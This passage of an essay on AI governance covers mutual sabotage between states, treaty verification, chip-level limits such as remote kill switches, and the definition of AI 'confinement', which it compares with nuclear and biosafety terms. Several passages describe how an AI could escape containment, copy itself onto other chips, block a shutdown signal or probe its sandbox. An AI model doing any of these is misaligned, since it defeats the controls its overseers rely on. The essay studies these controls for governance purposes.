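States might also hold one another back without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. A state has reason to fear a rival's project because the rival could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and may be able to dominate everyone else. The threatened state could therefore sabotage the project, first through covert operations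 that spoil training runs and eventually by physically attacking data centres. If every government expects this response, none has much to gain from trying to get far ahead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which also comes from MIRI's governance team, is more doubtful. It rates the danger of war under MAIM as high and the danger of losing control of AI as medium, but rates both as low under an internationally coordinated halt. These ratings are judgments by people who favour a halt, but their reasons are worth considering separately.

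Mutual sabotage depends on states being able to see and disrupt each other's AI projects. Both are probably feasible while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but would become harder if it needed only a few. A project's security must also fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI yet weak enough for a rival government to spy on the project and damage it. Sabotage might also provoke retaliation.

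Some years earlier, Barrett and Baum considered covert action against risky projects and compared it to Stuxnet, the computer virus that reportedly struck Iran's nuclear programme. They thought such attacks could slow a project temporarily but also cause a public backlash, make the project's leaders more determined and encourage them to hide their work. Hiding would especially harm MAIM, which works only if rivals can see what each other is doing.

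*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several measures that partly answer these objections. Governments would state in advance how they would escalate, let other states see into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities. Openness would reduce the incentive to strike on a mistaken suspicion. However, states would have to agree on how much to show each other and how to check it, which would bring them close to the early stages of MIRI's proposed agreement.

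MIRI's agreement also overlaps with MAIM in that it ultimately relies on the threat of force. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in keeping chips in a few known places, where they are easier to disable. They chose not to require remote sites because they think most data centres could be shut down without much harm to people nearby. The biggest difference is that the agreement lets a government prove that it has stopped work on superintelligence, while under MAIM it may have no reliable way to convince a nervous rival.

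In the fault tree, the threat of sabotage mainly affects P₂, because it discourages governments from building a seed AI. Deterring governments is easy to confuse with the tree's sixth condition, which concerns whether anything deters the superintelligence itself. An actual attack would count as prevention if it destroyed a half-finished training run, and as containment if it stopped an AI that was already improving itself.

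Treaties and sabotage both rely on the AI staying in data centres that people can find. After it has spread, the options are worse. They include Vermeer's hunter/killer AI and shutting down parts of the internet, which would also cut off everyone else who uses them.

### Limits built into chips

Inspectors in every data centre would be expensive and intrusive, so Scher and colleagues would like the chips to do some of their work. Their draft allows several kinds of limit on a chip or on its connections:

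- a cap on how fast it exchanges data with other chips, which would permit inference but prevent large-scale training
- a cap on its speed or on the numerical precision of its calculations
- a mechanism that reports how people are using it
- a remote switch that lets the executive council turn it off if nobody can verify that its owner is complying.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes a feature that reports a chip's location, which would help governments detect smuggling. This requires an upgrade to the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it. The paper describes the upgrade as a well-defined technical problem and enforcing export controls as the harder part.

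These measures all restrict hardware, which Barrett and Baum count as part of the AI system, but some depend more than others on people outside that system. A permanent cap on a chip's data rate works without further help once the manufacturer has set it, much like a metal box. A remote switch does nothing until the council decides to use it, and a location report helps only if someone reads it and responds. The switch is therefore a hybrid, built into the machine but operated from outside, and whether it still counts as confinement depends on how much outside effect the definition allows.

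A chip that runs until it receives a signal to stop would keep running if an AI blocked the signal. A chip that needs regular permission to run would stop if the AI blocked its connection, but a hospital's chips would also stop if their connection failed. With either design, anyone who stole the council's credentials might be able to disable a country's AI or lift the restrictions on it.

Nobody has yet built chip limits that Scher and colleagues would trust without inspectors. Their timetable comes from a 2024 report in which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that ideal mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and that less secure ones could be ready within months. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought the full two to five years still lay ahead, so the ideal mechanisms would be ready in late 2027 at the earliest. Manufacturers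 would then have to build them into new chips, which Aarne and colleagues thought might take four years. Scher and colleagues hope that adapting existing chips would take one or two years, if governments already knew where the chips were.

The estimate also assumes that the opponent is a capable state that tries to defeat the mechanism secretly and would suffer serious consequences if caught. A state that had openly abandoned the agreement would have less to lose, and so might an AI that was about to escape. Mechanisms that could resist either would presumably take longer to develop.

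The 2026 version of the proposal still says that remote attestation, which lets a distant inspector verify what software a chip is running, is at an early stage. Scher and colleagues add that such techniques would probably fail on chips in unknown locations, since an owner could refuse to install the new firmware. Governments could impose cruder limits now by requiring slow cables between chips, stationing inspectors in the building, and cutting the power to any machine the inspectors cannot check.

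## Where confinement ends: "to any significant extent" applied to the cases

Whether a remote switch inside a chip counts as confinement depends on how much a confinement measure may involve the rest of the world. Barrett and Baum write that confinement measures "by definition do not affect the rest of the world", or at least not "to any significant extent". They set no threshold for significance, and their only example of an insignificant effect is that somebody has to buy and install the metal box.

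Barrett and Baum disregard the purchase of the box, perhaps because it is cheap, because it happens only once, or because it plays no part in blocking radio waves.

### Four readings of the clause

There are at least four ways to complete the definition. None of them comes from Barrett and Baum, and each makes confinement depend on a different fact about the measure:

- Location: a measure is confinement if it sits inside the AI system.
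- Upkeep: a measure is confinement if it keeps working without anyone outside the system having to act.
- Size: a measure is confinement if its effects on everything outside the system are small.
- Mechanism: a measure is confinement if its outside effects are only a by-product and play no part in restricting the AI.

Location and size follow the wording of the definition, since "built into" refers to where a measure is and "extent" refers to how much it does. Upkeep and mechanism fit the contrast with AI enforcement, in which another AI has to keep monitoring its target and restrains it from outside.

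The size reading works only if the clause covers what the measure itself does to people, such as the expense or disruption it causes them, and leaves out the benefits they lose because the AI is confined. The purpose of confinement is to change what the AI does to the world, so those changes can't count against it. If developers seal off an AI that would have found a cure for malaria, many people die who would otherwise have lived, which is a very large effect on the rest of the world. If such lost benefits counted, the outside effects of confinement would grow with the AI's capability, and no restriction on a superintelligence could qualify as confinement.

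Those people include the developers, because no person is part of an AI system in Barrett and Baum's sense. A laboratory that pays for its own metal box is therefore part of the rest of the world.

### How the cases come out

In the table, "yes" means that the measure counts as confinement on that reading.

| Measure | Location | Upkeep | Size | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal box around one machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
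| Software that lets an AI only answer questions | Yes | Yes, unless it needs regular repairs | Yes | Yes |
| Human gatekeeper | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI enforcement | No | No | Depends on the enforcer | No |
| Chip limit: permanent cap on data rate | Yes, on chips the AI runs on | Yes | Depends on how many chips have it | Yes, on chips the AI runs on |
| Chip limit: remote switch | Partly: the switch is inside, but its operators are not | No | Depends on how many chips have it | No |
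| Treaty | No | No | No | No |

All four readings agree about the two easy cases, the metal box and the treaty. They also agree about the question-answering AI as long as its software needs no maintenance. If engineers have to patch the software every month, the case fails the upkeep reading but still passes the mechanism reading, because the engineers only maintain the barrier that blocks the AI.

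A gatekeeper, an employee who decides what an AI may send out, costs one salary, which could be much less than the price of a shielded room. If only the size of the measure mattered, the gatekeeper would count as confinement, but under Barrett and Baum's definition it does not, because a person is not part of the AI system.

AI enforcement ranges from Goertzel's Nanny, which would govern everyone's life, to a guardian program that ends a suspicious run in one laboratory and would affect almost nobody. Barrett and Baum put AI enforcement outside confinement without considering the enforcer's scale. This is some evidence that scale was not their main test, though they may have had only powerful enforcers in mind.

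Chip limits are the hardest case. A cap on the chips that an AI is using works like the box. But an AI that escapes will look for other chips, so a government that wants to stop it from spreading has to cap those too. A chip in a warehouse is not part of any AI system, so a cap on it restricts the AI only by making the outside world less useful to it. That cap fails on both location and mechanism. If the AI then copies itself onto the chip, the chip becomes hardware it runs on, and the cap becomes a built-in restriction without anyone changing it. The cap passes on upkeep in every case, since it works without help wherever the chip is.

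### From one box to a national rule

Under the size reading, the cases of one metal box and a treaty are clear, but there is no definite boundary between them. In a hypothetical example, one shielded machine costs $5,000. The developer then needs a cluster and shields a room for $200,000. The next project fills a data centre, and shielding the building costs $50 million and takes a year of construction. Finally, the government requires every advanced AI in the country to run in a shielded building with no outside connection, at a total cost of $50 billion.

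The rule costs ten million times as much as the box:

$50,000,000,000 ÷ $5,000 = 10,000,000 ≈ 2²³·³

The cost of the box therefore has to double a little over 23 times to reach the cost of the national rule. If doubling an insignificant cost never makes it significant, the cost of the national rule is insignificant too. Otherwise, somebody has to choose the doubling at which the cost becomes significant, and the definition gives no reason to choose the tenth, at about $5 million, over the fifteenth, at about $164 million.

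A vague term can still be useful, as "tall" is, but vagueness does more harm when important cases are borderline. The shielded data centre, which is roughly what Babcock and colleagues had in mind for heavy containment, is a borderline case of "to any significant extent", and it is the case developers would most want the definition to settle.

A relative measure does not help either, because the result depends on what the cost is compared with, and Barrett and Baum do not specify that. If shielding adds 5% to the cost of a building, it adds 5% whether a country has one such building or a thousand, so the national programme would be no more significant than a single site. Compared with a town's budget, however, the cost of shielding that single site might be enormous.

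The relevant difference between the data centre and the national rule is compulsion, not the amount of shielding. Before the rule, owners shield their own machines, whereas under it even unwilling owners have to comply and inspectors have to check that they have. The shields and the rule are separate measures. Each shield is still built into its own system, so on the location reading it is confinement however many others there are. The rule is an act of government and would not be confinement even if it applied to only one building. Barrett and Baum's review boards are similar, since a board can require a project to use containment but does not itself hold the AI in.

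### Whether "built into" is enough

If location sorts the cases this well, the clause about significance may be unnecessary. Barrett and Baum omit it in the body of their paper, where they describe confinement measures as "restrictions built into the AI's hardware or software" that keep the AI from gaining decisive strategic advantage. The sentence about outside effects appears only in the glossary. All their examples, including the box, the disconnected machine and the code that stops an AI from moving objects, count as confinement with or without the clause.

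The order of the glossary entry suggests why Barrett and Baum added the clause. They begin with the idea that a built-in measure has no outside effects at all. Taken literally, that would exclude any hardware that has to be bought, so they allow effects that are not significant and give the box as an example. On this reading, the clause is meant to include measures rather than exclude them. The box would still count as confinement if the whole sentence were deleted.

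The clause matters only for measures that are built into the machine and still have large effects outside it. Such measures are odd, but a radio jammer fitted instead of a box would be one. The jammer drowns out every signal for a kilometre around, which stops the AI from transmitting to anyone but also cuts off ambulance radios. It is as much a part of the machine as the box would be, so it would count as confinement if the clause did not exclude it. The mechanism reading excludes it too, because the jammer stops the AI from being heard by creating noise outside the machine.

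Suppose the developer packs the data centre with explosives that go off if the AI tries to leave, and the blast would also flatten the next street. Destroying the street does nothing to restrict the AI, so on the mechanism reading the explosives are confinement. On the size reading they are not, and this seems closer to what Barrett and Baum wrote, since few people would call the loss of a street insignificant. The clause is therefore not quite redundant, because it excludes built-in measures that harm bystanders. But "built into" is enough to classify the measures developers usually propose.

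That depends heavily on the phrase "built into", which is itself problematic. A footnote in the paper describes other kinds of containment as measures "not built into the AI itself", while the glossary uses "the AI itself" to mean only the software. Read strictly, the footnote would exclude a metal box from confinement, although the glossary calls the box confinement. Barrett and Baum evidently meant the whole system in both places. Even then, it is unclear whether a whole building can be part of the system.

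### Nuclear safety and biosafety

Nuclear safety uses the same two words to distinguish a task from the means of doing it, rather than the inside of a system from the outside. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) currently defines confinement, in the 2022 interim edition of its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary*, as the "prevention or control of releases of radioactive material to the environment", both in operation and in accidents. It defines containment as the "methods or physical structures" meant to stop or limit such releases and the spread of the material.

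In AI, this usage would make confinement the state in which the AI does not get out, and containment the box, the software and the gatekeeper. It would also distinguish trying to keep the AI in from succeeding, just as a nuclear engineer can say that the containment is still standing but confinement has failed. Barrett and Baum's terms do not make this distinction.

The IAEA doesn't divide containment into inner and outer kinds. Its term covers the metal tube around the fuel pellets in a reactor and, for buried waste, the packaging, backfill and surrounding natural rock. A separate term, institutional control, covers an authority's control of a waste site, for example through monitoring and surveillance. That distinction is close to the upkeep reading, because the rock keeps holding the waste after everyone has left, whereas an authority can watch the site only while it exists.

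Even the nuclear field uses the words inconsistently. In the rules for transporting radioactive material, a containment system keeps the material from leaking, while a confinement system keeps it from starting a nuclear chain reaction. The IAEA discussed this with experts, who agreed that the second idea needed its own term but could give no compelling reason for choosing "confinement".

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs draw a line closer to Barrett and Baum's. The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* defines primary containment as physical measures "placed directly at the level of the hazard", such as a ventilated safety cabinet or the sealed cups that hold samples in a centrifuge. Secondary containment comes from the design and construction of the laboratory, including its airlocks, ventilation and waste water treatment.

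The division is based on location, but it moves with the hazard. Some agricultural laboratories study animals too large for a cabinet or small cage, so the building itself acts as the primary barrier. In fieldwork, where there may be no cabinet, the worker's protective clothing can be the primary barrier. A barrier is primary if nothing else stands between it and the germs, whatever its size. By the same reasoning, if an AI runs on every computer in a data centre, the building's shielded walls do the same job as the metal box around one machine, which supports counting the shielded building as confinement.

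The World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual, Fourth Edition* (2020) uses Barrett and Baum's phrase, defining engineering controls as measures "built into the design of a laboratory or laboratory equipment" to contain hazards. The definition has no clause about effects on the rest of the world, and it covers the whole laboratory, so it includes both primary and secondary containment. Engineering controls are distinct from what people do, but containment includes both. WHO defines it as a "combination of physical design parameters and operational practices", so a trained worker following the rules is part of it. UNC calls strict adherence to standard techniques the most important element of containment.

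Evidence from laboratories suggests that the difference between equipment and practice matters. A review that WHO cites attributes most recent laboratory infections to human factors rather than to malfunctioning engineering controls. The causes included untrained staff, needle injuries and missing protective equipment. The comparison with AI is imperfect because, unlike a virus, a capable AI might search its sandbox for weaknesses. Engineered barriers could therefore account for a larger share of failures with AI than with germs. But the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests was a human mistake, similar to those made in laboratories.

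None of these definitions classifies a measure by the size of its outside effects. Cost matters later, when a laboratory decides what to do. WHO wants safety measures to be proportionate and affordable, and a laboratory that cannot reduce a risk to an acceptable level may have to give up the work. Barrett and Baum's clause puts part of that decision into the definition, so a measure could stop being confinement just because it became expensive.

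WHO's experience is also a reason to be wary of defining "significant" by a number. Earlier editions of its manual sorted germs into risk groups and laboratories into containment levels. Readers wrongly came to believe that a germ's risk group determined the level of laboratory it needed, regardless of the procedure or the skill of the people doing it. In the current edition, WHO asks laboratories to assess the risk of each activity instead. UNC still uses four levels, but it also warns that a germ's risk group doesn't determine which level it needs.

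### What depends on the line

Where confinement ends makes very little difference to the fault tree, because confinement and AI enforcement both act on the same event, a superintelligence escaping from its containment. A measure that cuts the probability of that event from 0.4 to 0.2 does so whichever category it belongs to. The boundary matters to the model only because Barrett and Baum leave most measures by the rest of society out of their list of interventions, so someone who classifies a measure as one of these might forget to estimate its effect.

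The line between confinement and containment matters more to the people who have to carry out a measure. A laboratory can usually confine its own AI without asking anyone, since it owns the machine and writes the software, but it cannot bring a treaty into force and has no right to disable another company's AI. The location of a measure is therefore a fair guide to who can act alone, though it is less reliable as a guide to who has the final say, because an authority can impose rules even on measures that are entirely built in.

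The guidelines in NIH (2024) require any institution that accepts money from the US National Institutes of Health for research on recombinant or synthetic genetic material to apply NIH's containment rules to all its research of that kind, including projects funded by others. If it does not, NIH may suspend its funding or require it to get approval in advance. A safety cabinet is a built-in measure, but scientists covered by the guidelines must use one when the guidelines call for it.

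Barrett and Baum had something similar in mind for AI. They compare their review boards to the US government's reviews of risky biomedical research, which help determine whether a project gets funding and what safety procedures it must follow. Withholding government funding would have less effect on a company that relies on private investors, so an AI review board would probably need legal powers instead.

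None of the four readings deals with the difficulty of consent. When NIH supports research in a country without its own rules for such work, a review committee must approve the project and the host government must accept it in writing. The laboratory's equipment may have no noticeable effect on that country, but an escaped organism could. Barrett and Baum's clause covers only a measure's effects on the rest of the world, not the effects of its failure. A metal box around a very dangerous AI could have no significant outside effects and still give the neighbours good reason to want a say. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's security tests, although it suffered much of the harm when the tests' isolation failed.

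The categories also don't separate measures by who pays for them. A developer normally pays for a box. If every chip came with a cap on its data rate, which would be just as built in as the box, everyone who buys chips would pay, including weather forecasters and film studios that would never build a dangerous AI. The size reading is vague, but it is the only one of the four that takes the amount of this burden into account.

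Whether people can reduce the burden on outsiders depends on how the restriction works. If an outside effect is only a by-product, people can reduce it or pay compensation for it without weakening the restriction, for example by finding a cheaper metal for the box. If the effect is what restricts the AI, reducing it weakens the restriction. A jammer that disturbed nobody would also let the AI transmit, and a treaty that required nothing of anyone would restrain no AI. Governments that want a less intrusive agreement therefore have to accept less protection or find another way to provide it, such as building the inspectors' checks into the chips.

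These differences would become pressing if the definition became law. People can use a definition in ways its authors did not intend. The preface to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the main American guide to the subject, describes it as advice rather than regulation, but acknowledges that some people may use it as regulation anyway. Suppose a law let developers choose their own confinement measures but required a permit for any other containment. Under Barrett and Baum's wording, a company that wanted to install the jammer could argue that a kilometre of radio silence was not significant, and the regulator would have no numerical threshold to cite in reply.

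A rule based on location or upkeep would be easier to apply, because an inspector could examine the machine or list the people who must keep acting for the restriction to work. A rule based on mechanism would require an argument about cause and effect, and one based on size would require the legislature to set a numerical threshold. Lawmakers could also avoid the word and require a permit whenever a measure imposes duties or serious burdens on people outside the company. That would cover the jammer, the explosives and the national rule, but not the metal box.
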